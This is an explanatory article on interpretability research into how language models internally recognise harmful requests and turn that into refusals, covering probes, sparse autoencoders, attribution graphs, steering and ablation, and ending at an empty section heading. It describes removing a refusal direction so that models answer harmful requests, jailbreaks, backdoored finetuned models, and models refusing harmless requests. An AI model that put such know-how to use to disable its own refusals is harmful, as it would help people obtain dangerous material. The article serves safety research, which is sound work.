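# Internal harm recognition in language models and the lag before refusal

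## How can anyone tell what a model has recognised?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a vast body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it again to answer questions, follow instructions, and decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or defrauding a relative. A refusal is the model's visible decision to decline a request, in line with the developer's policy.

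Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. In many models, these numbers differ between harmful and harmless requests before any refusal appears, and sometimes even when the model goes on to comply. Recognition here means an internal signal that distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one. It does not imply awareness, since a spam filter distinguishes junk mail from ordinary mail in the same sense. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), borrows its framework from theories of human consciousness but takes no position on subjective experience.

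### How a model processes a request

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For every token in the conversation, the model keeps a list of 2,880 numbers, called the residual stream, and each of its 36 layers updates that list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

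Each layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps of a layer roughly as follows, where h is the activation:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) then transforms each token's list separately. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token it belongs to. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it and starts again.

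A model's attention covers only the current token and earlier ones, so the activation at the tenth token can draw only on tokens one to ten. The requests "How can I read my partner's text messages without them finding out?" and "How can I read my partner's text messages aloud in the car?" therefore produce identical activations up to the word "messages", and no instrument could tell them apart there. A signal can reflect the whole request only from its last token onwards.

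Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for software developers, explains that a chat is one sequence of tokens, and that a template inserts control tokens to mark who is speaking. The assistant-start tokens are the template tokens between the user's request and the first word of the answer. Without them, a model may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying to it. Some models have no dedicated marker for the assistant; in Mistral-7B-Instruct, the marker that closes the user's message comes directly before the reply. Researchers often take readings at these tokens because they have no content of their own, but attention can bring them information from the whole request, and the model produces the first word of the answer at the last of them. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, researchers can also take readings from that text. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*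 (2025) takes readings both at the template tokens and as an average over the whole reasoning text.

### Why the answer is weak evidence

Developers teach refusal mostly in the later stage of training. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the initial training text and then used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. As Barez and colleagues put it, the designers of a model specify how it learns but not what it learns. This kind of training makes the model likely to refuse the right requests, but it does not determine the internal process that produces the refusals.

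When a model explains how to read a partner's messages in secret, it may have had nothing inside it that distinguished the request from an innocent one, or it may have had a clear internal signal of harm that failed to produce a refusal. The text of the answer could be the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case the model needs to learn more about what is harmful, and in the second the link from signal to refusal needs strengthening. The same uncertainty applies to every successful jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

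Refusals are also ambiguous evidence of what a model has recognised. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the model Gemma 7B for three health benefits of yoga while adding a particular vector to its activations. The model refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The request mentioned no danger, and the added vector had caused the refusal. The reason a model gives is therefore poor evidence of what caused its refusal.

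A refusal is easier to measure than its cause. Researchers often search answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". A finer method uses the model's scores for the first word of its answer. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) compares the scores of typical refusal openings with those of typical compliant ones to measure how strongly the model leans towards refusal before it writes anything. In Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the models tested, all 300 recorded refusals opened with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I", so the first word is a good indicator of refusal in that model.

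### Averages and probes

The simplest way to look for recognition is to subtract one average from another. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations of each group at a chosen layer and token, and took the difference:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations. A new request's score is how far its activation lies along that direction.

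A made-up model with only two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Suppose three harmful and three harmless requests give these activations:

| Request | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (3, 5) | 5.8 |
| Harmful B | (4, 4) | 5.6 |
| Harmful C | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| Harmless A | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| Harmless B | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Harmless C | (2, 0) | 1.2 |

The harmful mean is (4, 5) and the harmless mean is (1, 1), so their difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). The score of any activation is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful mean scores 6.4 and the harmless mean 1.4, and a natural threshold is halfway between them, at 3.9. The new request, about the partner's messages, has activation (2, 5). Its score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2, which puts it on the harmful side regardless of what the model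 goes on to answer.

What the direction represents depends on how the two groups differed. A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, measured at the end of the request, is a harmfulness direction. A direction is called a refusal direction if removing it stops refusals and adding it causes them. Chat models refuse nearly all the plainly harmful requests in such test sets, so a single subtraction can easily mix harmfulness and refusal. It can also pick up an incidental difference, such as length if the harmful requests happen to be shorter.

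A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the example, the weights were 0.6 and 0.8 and came straight from the averages. Training instead sets a probe's weights to make the fewest errors on labelled examples, so numbers that vary a lot for unrelated reasons can count for less. Developers already run probes on deployed models because they need so little compute.

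A flexible enough classifier can find a pattern in almost anything, so Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on randomly assigned labels as a check. If the second probe scores nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model. They also advise keeping probes simple, because a complicated probe may compute the answer from more basic information in the activation. Researchers would then mistake the probe's harm detection for the model's.

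### Features

Unlike averages and probes, sparse autoencoders do not require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A single number in an activation, or a single neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, so the numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list, under a penalty that keeps nearly all the entries at zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from the few nonzero entries. Each entry corresponds to a pattern in the activations, which is called a feature when it responds to one recognisable concept.

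In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders to rewrite Claude 3 Sonnet's activations as combinations of up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and in pictures. Others respond to deception, to security holes in code, or to dangerous and criminal content, and features of this last kind are harm features. People or other models label each feature afterwards by looking at the passages that activate it most. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, but not all of it, and about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also warn against inferring much from the existence of a feature, because a model can represent lying without lying.

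It is doubtful that features detect harm any better than a plain probe. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which they did not consistently beat simple linear methods at reading out a known property. Features are more useful for discovering unknown properties and for following a computation from one step to the next. For the latter, researchers use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder feature therefore represents something the layer did, and researchers can trace which features feed which others until they reach the answer. Anthropic used a version that spans many layers to find harm features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers are then studying an approximation of the model, which can be rough. Barez and colleagues report that when transcoders replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model,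 its top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Corrections for each prompt close that gap but require holding the attention patterns fixed.

### Turning activations into words

Some newer tools produce text. The oldest of these, the logit lens, takes an activation from an earlier layer and converts it into word scores, as the model's last step normally does with the final layer. It works badly in early layers, which encode information differently from the last one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects for this difference. It estimates how a small change in an activation would alter the model's current and later word scores, averaged over a thousand prompts. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation makes more likely. After post-training, words related to safety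 concerns appear in these lists while Claude is still processing the user's message. The lens works best for single-token concepts, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

Other tools describe activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second rebuilds the activation from that description alone. The first copy's reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. The rebuilt activations capture 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. The descriptions are fluent but sometimes wrong. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore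 trust themes that recur over several neighbouring tokens more than details.

The describing model may also add its own judgement of harm. Barez and colleagues describe a common failure in which the describing model infers the original prompt and comments on that. Because the describing model can itself tell harmful requests from harmless ones, it may write "a dangerous request" even when the activation contained only the words of the prompt.

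### Information that is present and information the model uses

All these tools show what someone can extract from an activation, but not whether the model uses that information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the difference with a tiny network that adds three numbers. The network has three units. The first holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the third number. The output copies the second unit and ignores the other two. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4. A probe on the first unit can always read the sum of the first two numbers correctly, but replacing that 5 with a zero leaves the output at 9.

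*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied trained image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the image that contained the objects, but swapping those activations between images did not change the answer. In the middle layers, swapping did change the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count. A weak probe result therefore doesn't prove that the model isn't using the information.

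To find out what a model uses, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Steering adds a direction and ablation removes it. With r as a direction of length one and α as the strength, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) writes them as

steering: x′ = x + αr

ablation: x′ = x − (x · r)r

where x · r is the score from the worked example. Steering harmless request B, at (1, 2), with strength 5 moves it to (4, 6), and its score rises from 2.2 to 7.2. Ablating the direction from the request about the partner's messages moves it from (2, 5) to (−1.12, 0.84), where the score is exactly zero and everything at right angles to the direction is as it was. If the model now answers a request it used to refuse, the direction mattered.

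*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a steering experiment on a small model, Gemma-2-2b-it. When asked how to get a client to transfer payment for a service, the model gave ordinary advice about contracts and invoices. The researchers then added a feature for scams to the activations of the prompt, but not the answer, early in the network. The model replied that it would not explain how to scam people. The experiment covered three prompts, all hand-picked to be near the border of refusal, so it is weak evidence of how often this would work.

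Interventions need controls, because any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes. As a control, the study of audio models removed random directions in the same way as the refusal direction, and this changed its measure of the lean towards refusal by no more than 0.02 at any site. Even a convincing result is not a full explanation, because the intervention may act through several features at once. If ablation has no effect, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

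*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) combined probing with intervention. It split activations into features and ranked them by how much a probe relied on them, and separately by how strongly the model's output depended on them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. Much of the information a good probe uses may therefore have little effect on the model's decision.

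A monitor that flags harmful requests can use any internal signal that reliably identifies them, even if that signal doesn't affect the model's response. Explaining why a model refuses, or why it failed to, requires identifying the signal the model uses.

### Three kinds of lag

The lag between recognition and refusal can mean three different things. The request about the partner's text messages illustrates each, using invented figures.

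The lag across layers occurs while the model processes a single token. Suppose that, at the last assistant-start token of a 36-layer model, the harm score crosses its threshold at layer 14 and the lean towards refusal appears at layer 23, a lag of nine layers. The user never notices this lag, because all 36 layers run before the first word of the answer appears.

The lag across tokens is the number of tokens between the point where the harm score crosses its threshold and the point where the model starts to refuse. The score may cross its threshold at the final "out" of the request, while the model begins its reply with advice about shared phone accounts and declines only after forty tokens. By then some of the harmful answer may already be on the screen.

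Measuring the lag across turns requires a conversation with several turns. For example, a user might ask how message backups work, then how to open a partner's backup on another device, then how to switch off the login alert. If the harm signal appears in the model's activations at the second question but the model doesn't refuse until the third, the lag is one turn, and the model has answered the second question despite the signal.

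Every such figure depends on the instrument and on where the researchers set the thresholds. If a probe finds nothing at layer 8, the information may still be there in a form the probe cannot detect, and the true lag would then be longer than the measured one. It is just as easy to overestimate the lag. A probe that has only learned to respond to the words "without them finding out" would flag the request about the text messages very early, but it would also flag a harmless request from someone planning a surprise party.

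## Which internal features respond to harm, and how do they lead to a refusal?

Much of the research on this question builds on a June 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. They found a refusal direction in all 13 open-weight chat models they examined, which ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. When they removed that direction, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers to requests from a set of 100 harmful instructions.

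The post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* offers a rough hypothesis for why one direction might be enough: a wide range of harmful prompts all activate the same intermediate feature, roughly "should refuse", and refusal depends on that feature. On this hypothesis, a request about poison and a request about fraud start out as quite different activations, but both go on to activate the "should refuse" feature.

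### One direction or several

The 2024 method subtracts one average from another, which always yields exactly one direction, so it could not have revealed a second even if the model used several. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025, cites work by other groups that found many refusal directions at right angles to one another, and other work that describes them as a cone.

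Directions at right angles are independent, meaning that removing one from an activation doesn't change its score along the others. A cone is the set of all mixtures of a few directions with positive weights. If d₁ and d₂ span a cone of refusal directions, then d₁ + d₂ and 3d₁ + d₂ also cause refusals, and subtracting averages might return any of these mixtures. On this view, the direction found in the 2024 experiments does control refusal, but it doesn't follow that the model has only one such direction.

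Anthropic's researchers traced a refusal step by step, which led them to suggest that the direction may represent harm in general rather than the assistant's refusal. Later experiments tested this distinction by measuring the two separately.

### Tracing one refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the prompt "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia". Mixing the two products produces chloramine, a toxic gas. The model will write an advertisement for either one alone, so it has to combine the two words to refuse.

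The researchers built an attribution graph, which maps the features active on one prompt and estimates how much each contributes to later features and to a chosen output word. Anthropic had finetuned the model to begin refusals with "I apologize", so the researchers traced the graph backwards from "I". Features for the specific danger help activate general harmful-request features, which help activate refusal features, and these make the model more likely to output "I".

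*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes the links in more detail for a blunter prompt, "How do I make a bomb?". The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which in turn activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. These combine with features that respond to the chat format, with a user asking and an assistant answering, to activate a cluster of features for harmful requests and refusals, which promotes "I". The chat features matter because the early harm features also respond to ordinary prose about weapons, where there is nothing to refuse.

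An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the model, so the researchers tested it by ablating key features and recording the answer, always taking the most likely next token. Such interventions stopped the model from refusing. They concluded that their results were consistent with a direction that mediates refusal, but that "harm" might be a better name for it. Alternatively, they noted, Claude 3.5 Haiku may have had stronger safety training than the older open models, in which case stopping a refusal would require intervening further upstream, nearer the harm features, whatever the 2024 direction represents.

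In another experiment, the researchers used a disguised bomb request that the model does not refuse at first, and activated a "make a bomb" feature at ten times its usual strength. Harmful-request features became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Steering with general features for the word "bomb" raised the probability of an immediate refusal to at most 6%. So in that prompt, the harmful-request features depended on a representation of what the user wanted done, not just of the topic.

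The same model also opens with "I apologize" when it lacks an answer, but a different circuit produces that response. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises because the name is unfamiliar and its "can't answer" features, which are active by default in any chat, stay on. Features for familiar people, such as Michael Jordan, turn them off. By contrast, harm features have to become active before the model refuses a request as harmful. Counting every apology as a refusal of a harmful request therefore mixes two mechanisms.

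### The pattern across 200 prompts

A circuit traced on one prompt may not apply to others. The transcoder that Anthropic used also provides global weights, which estimate how strongly any feature influences any other across prompts. Using these weights, the researchers found that features for particular harms feed into a general harmful-request feature, which in turn feeds into refusal features deeper in the model. Many of the features for particular harms also respond outside chats.

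They then built attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public set of requests that chat models should refuse, and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these were strongly connected to one another in the global weights. They fell loosely into several groups by meaning. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a single yes-or-no classifier for harm, and fits the cone better than the single direction.

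The graphs show which features are active, but not how attention patterns form or why a feature stayed inactive. The researchers say there is a "very significant likelihood" that the method misses computation that matters for safety.

### Harm features acting on refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the same order of events in two open-weight chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To find the features that contribute to refusal, they compared pairs of requests, such as listing the steps to build a bomb and listing the steps to build a cake. A feature contributes to refusal if replacing its activation on the bomb request with its activation on the cake request makes the model less likely to begin its reply with "I" and more likely to begin with "Here". Testing every feature this way would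 be slow, so they estimated all the effects at once with a linear approximation. They considered only the ten features in each layer most closely aligned with the refusal direction, and kept the 20 with the largest effects.

Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, while others appeared in only some. Suppressing the shared features led to harmful answers much more often than suppressing the category-specific ones, even when the specific features came from the category being tested. In Llama, suppressing the specific features alone had almost no effect. Yeo and colleagues infer that the specific features encode topics such as violence or drugs and trigger refusal indirectly, while the shared features cause it more directly.

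To check the direction of influence, they turned down the upstream harm features and measured how much this suppressed the refusal features and lowered the probability of "I" as the first word. As a control, they did the same with random features. The table gives averages over the seven categories.

| Model | Features turned down | Suppression of refusal features | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
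| Gemma | Harm features | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma | Random features | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama | Harm features | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama | Random features | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In Llama, random features also affected the refusal features (0.19 in the control), so part of the harm features' effect on them probably comes from disturbing the model at all. Yeo and colleagues found that Llama was more sensitive to interventions in general. Its harm features still had more than twice the effect of random ones on the refusal features and about nine times the effect on the first word.

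The links between features and refusal can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* includes a question about running a wet lab experiment on a new bacterium, which Gemma-2-2b-it normally answers. Activating a feature for "infectious disease", a subject often associated with danger, was enough to make the model refuse.

### What pretraining supplies and what finetuning adds

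Features at the start of the chain respond to different kinds of text than later ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an early feature for backdoors in the context of hacking responds mostly to text like that in pretraining data, while the later harmful-request features respond mostly to a user's messages in a chat. Anthropic's researchers also found very few refusal features in transcoders trained only on pretraining text.

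They hypothesize from these observations that a model learns many separate categories of harm during pretraining, because people write about weapons, fraud and abuse. Finetuning would then connect those categories to more general harmful-request features, which trigger refusals. If this is right, safety training adds little to what a model knows about danger and mostly connects that existing knowledge to a new response.

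The observation about dictionaries is weaker support than it looks, because a transcoder learns features from the text it is trained on, and ordinary pretraining text contains few examples of chatbots refusing requests. A model could have refusal features that are missing from a dictionary trained on such text.

Comparing the same model before and after finetuning is a better test. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on base models, which have had only pretraining, and applied them to the finetuned chat versions. Across six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the autoencoders lost only about 7 to 9% in reconstruction accuracy. But on tokens where the two versions' activations differed most, the overlap between their active features was only 10 to 50%. Galichin and colleagues use the term feature drift for this pattern, in which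 the features stay much the same but when they activate changes.

Their case study of refusal used Gemma-2-2B. They ranked the autoencoder's 65,536 features by how much more active each was on harmful than on harmless instructions, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only five features were in the top 64 of both lists. They then mixed the features from each list to get as close as possible to the chat model's refusal direction, and tested both mixtures on the chat model.

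Removing the mixture made from the chat model's list cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as large a drop as from removing the refusal direction itself. Adding this mixture to harmless requests caused refusals about half the time. Removing the mixture made from the base model's list left about 70% of answers safe, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

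The features that came to control refusal in Gemma existed before finetuning, which supports the idea that finetuning reuses what pretraining provides. In Anthropic's hypothesis, finetuning links existing harm categories to general harmful-request features. But most of the features that came to control refusal in Gemma weren't the ones that had responded most to harmful instructions before finetuning. Finetuning seems to have repurposed them from other functions.

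Finetuning may still create some of the refusal mechanism. The mixture of 64 features had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the refusal direction (1 would mean identical), so it accounted for about a quarter of it. An autoencoder trained on a base model cannot learn a feature that finetuning created, so any such feature would be in the other three quarters. Galichin and colleagues cite other researchers who trained a joint autoencoder on both versions of a model and found concepts specific to the finetuned one, including apologising. The refusal experiment also covers only one layer of one small model. Finetuning seems to rely heavily on existing features, but these results don't rule out that it also adds new ones.

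The same results are also relevant to the older question of how many refusal directions there are. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.51, or about 59 degrees apart, stopped refusals about equally well, as one would expect if refusal directions form a cone.

### Counting harm features

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and labelled 1,758 safety-related features in four areas: pornography, politics, violence and terror. To find candidate features, they wrote 10,000 pairs of queries. One query in each pair contained a sensitive concept, and the other omitted it but otherwise kept the wording as close as possible. A feature became a candidate if it was active on enough of the sensitive queries and on few of their counterparts.

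A reasoning model then wrote a label for each feature from passages that activated it to different degrees. To grade the label, a model used it to predict which segments of a text would activate the feature, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the predictions and the actual activations. A perfect score would be 1. Labels by DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.33, those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.29, and those by QwQ-32B 0.19. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about a tenth of the variation, so a typical label leaves out most of what determines when its feature is active.

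The number of harm features found also depends heavily on how many features the autoencoder allows to be active at a time. In one layer, an autoencoder that allowed 20 yielded 366 safety features. The count rose to 1,160 with 200, fell to 264 with 1,000, and reached zero with 2,000. The figure of 1,758 therefore depends on the autoencoders used as much as on Qwen.

Some features in the map related to adult content do not represent harm, such as those labelled "Terms related to women" and "Women's social roles". Such words are common in pornographic queries but harmless in themselves. It is fair to call these features safety-related, but a monitor that treated their activity as recognition of harm could wrongly flag harmless text about women.

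### Single neurons as detectors

Autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. A neuron is one unit inside an MLP that computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Two groups argued in November 2026 that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of the model's neurons had either one role or one role that far outweighed the others. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish a passage that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. This score is not comparable to Safe-SAIL's because Safe-SAIL used a harder test, which asked for the exact segments.

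Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John". Someone who had only seen it respond to the first question might have labeled it a hacking neuron.

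In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, used neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, with no training or labelled examples. The selection was based on the passages that activated each neuron most, automatic descriptions of the neuron, and the words that the Jacobian lens associated with its output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Developers who already have labelled data therefore have little reason to switch, but neurons look more useful for a new kind of harm that has no collected examples yet.

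Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of base models with those of versions that researchers had deliberately finetuned to have hidden faults, such as a backdoor that a particular trigger activates. Finetuning again reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. This is fairly independent support for the view that Galichin and colleagues take, because the comparison involved behaviour other than refusal and examined neurons rather than an autoencoder's features.

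An earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), searched for neurons by their effect on behaviour rather than their meaning. It compared activations and identified about 5% of all neurons as responsible for safe behaviour. A detector based on these neurons could predict whether an answer would contain harmful content before the model began writing it. However, many of the neurons also mattered for helpfulness. Activating them in the pattern that helpfulness training produces made the model less safe, and the reverse pattern made it less helpful. Because of this overlap, not every neuron involved in safe behaviour can be interpreted as a signal of harm.

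### Labels drawn from narrow data

Nearly all of this evidence relies on someone having named the features correctly. Anthropic reported having trouble with this in its April 2025 *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal notes that it asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting.

Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the letters B O M B and told it to put them together and explain how to make one, and the model refused. In the attribution graph, features for "bomb" led almost directly to harmful-request features, and the researchers found nothing that seemed specific to making a bomb. If the graph was right, the word "make" should hardly matter, so they tested this by replacing it with "detect". The model still refused, saying that it does not give advice about creating explosives.

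Yet some features in that graph did appear to be about making bombs, judging by the passages displayed beside them. Those passages came from an open-source dataset with too narrow a range of text. Anthropic's researchers had chosen their labels using different data. To show the problem, they wrote new prompts and measured how strongly one feature from the "bomb" group activated on them. The percentages are relative to that feature's strongest activation in the displayed passages.

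| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| A username containing "bombayrocks" | 114.9% |
| A question about what "bomb" means in slang | 113.5% |
| A request for a meme about a bomb emoji | 111.6% |
| "How to make a bomb" | 89.3% |

The feature responds to "bomb" in almost any setting, including as part of the name Bombay, which fits the model's refusal to explain how to detect a bomb. Labeling the feature "making a bomb" would make the refusal look like a response to what the user had asked for. Even the corrected label does not fully explain the refusal, because a "bomb" feature in the graph was more active on the plain question "How do I detect a bomb?", which the model answers. When the researchers traced the early harmful-request features further back, they mostly reached error nodes, which represent computation the transcoder failed to capture.

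A harmful-request feature from the same graph was harder to interpret. It reached 78.8% on "How do I make a bomb?" and 78.2% on a question about what *The Anarchist Cookbook* contains. It responded most strongly, at 110.3%, to a constructed prompt that suggested searching online for a violent political group, *The Anarchist Cookbook* and bomb-making together. Anthropic advises researchers to ask what kinds of text a dataset leaves out, and to try their own prompts before they trust a feature's label.

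## Is judging a request harmful separate from deciding to refuse it?

In the circuits that researchers have traced, features for harmful requests feed into features for refusal, which looks like a judgement followed by a decision. But the two signals nearly always occur together, so the exceptions are the informative cases. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused, to see whether the activations tracked the harmfulness of the request or the model's refusal.

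### Two positions and four groups of requests

Zhao and colleagues studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They had noticed that a model refuses harmful requests much less often if the prompt leaves out the template tokens that normally follow the request and mark the start of the assistant's turn. The request is the same in both cases, so at least some refusals seem to form at those tokens.

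They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the answer begins. The entire request is available at both positions, so a difference in activations must come from what the model computes in between.

For each model, they sorted plain requests, without jailbreaks, into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and answered, harmful but answered, and harmless but refused. The model behaved as its developers intended in the first two groups, so they used the activations from those groups to form two clusters at every layer. They then measured which cluster the activations for each request in the other two groups were closer to.

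| Exception | Closer cluster at the last token of the request | Closer cluster at the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

The exceptions were harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused. Their activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request, but by the model's behaviour at the end of the prompt, a few template tokens later. Suppose a model explains how to read a partner's messages in secret. On this pattern, its activation at the end of the request would resemble those for harmful requests it refuses, and by the end of the prompt it would resemble those for harmless requests it answers.

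The harm pattern is narrowly confined. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares neighbouring tokens, and both kinds of exception fell on the correct side in all the models only at the last token of the request.

The clusters at the end of the prompt might still reflect harmfulness, with the model misjudging some requests at that point and answering or refusing them because of the mistake. Zhao and colleagues raised this objection themselves, and they turned to steering because clustering can't resolve it.

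### Why steering alone does not settle it

Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and the refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In their slides, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2, an angle of about 84 degrees.

Adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse them. The harmfulness direction could have this effect because judging a request harmful leads to refusal, or because it is just another refusal direction that has nothing to do with harm. The wide angle between the two directions doesn't rule out the second explanation, since other groups have found several refusal directions at right angles to one another. A better test needs a task in which judging a request harmful and leaning towards refusal produce different words.

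### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues built such a task by describing a user's request to the model and asking, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pattern, in which harmful requests get negative replies and harmless ones get agreeable replies. The right answer for a harmful request is now "Certainly", a word that usually opens a helpful answer.

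They then steered the model in both directions. The table shows the pattern for one harmless and one harmful example from Zhao and colleagues.

| What the user wants | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

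Adding the harmfulness direction made the model answer that making a cake could cause harm, whereas a push towards refusal words would have kept the answer at "No". The direction also makes the model refuse ordinary requests, which it would not do if it simply promoted agreeable words. A change in how harmful the model judges the request to be explains both results.

The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, since the answer was already "No". The bomb example is stronger because adding the refusal direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No", so the model denied that a request for a bomb could cause harm. If this direction had represented harm, adding more of it would have left "Certainly" in place.

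This bears on the suggestion by Anthropic's researchers that "harm" might be a better name for the direction Arditi and colleagues found. That direction also came from the tokens after the request, and in the reply inversion task a direction from that position behaves like a refusal direction rather than a harm direction.

"Refusal" has a rather shallow meaning here, though, because a model that answers "No" has given a wrong answer rather than declined to answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction directly triggers words that mean refusal. The decision to decline, as opposed to those words, could depend on something else. Because the model had to choose between two words, the test also doesn't show what the direction would do to a free answer, which might well be an outright refusal.

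### Differences between kinds of harm

Harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. This agrees with the split Yeo and colleagues found between category-specific and shared features.

The harmfulness directions are still related to one another. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) extracted separate directions for many subtypes of harm and found that they span a low-rank subspace, meaning that a few dimensions account for most of them. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that directions for refusing harmful requests are highly consistent across tasks. Steering against a single direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. That study varied the task rather than the kind of harm, so it supports only part of the contrast between harmfulness and refusal directions.

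Zhao and colleagues suggest that the contrast may help explain why finetuning a model to accept unsafe requests in one area can make it unsafe in others. Such finetuning may mostly alter the refusal signal, which all areas share, and leave the more specific harm signals unchanged. They did not test this explanation.

### What finetuning leaves in place

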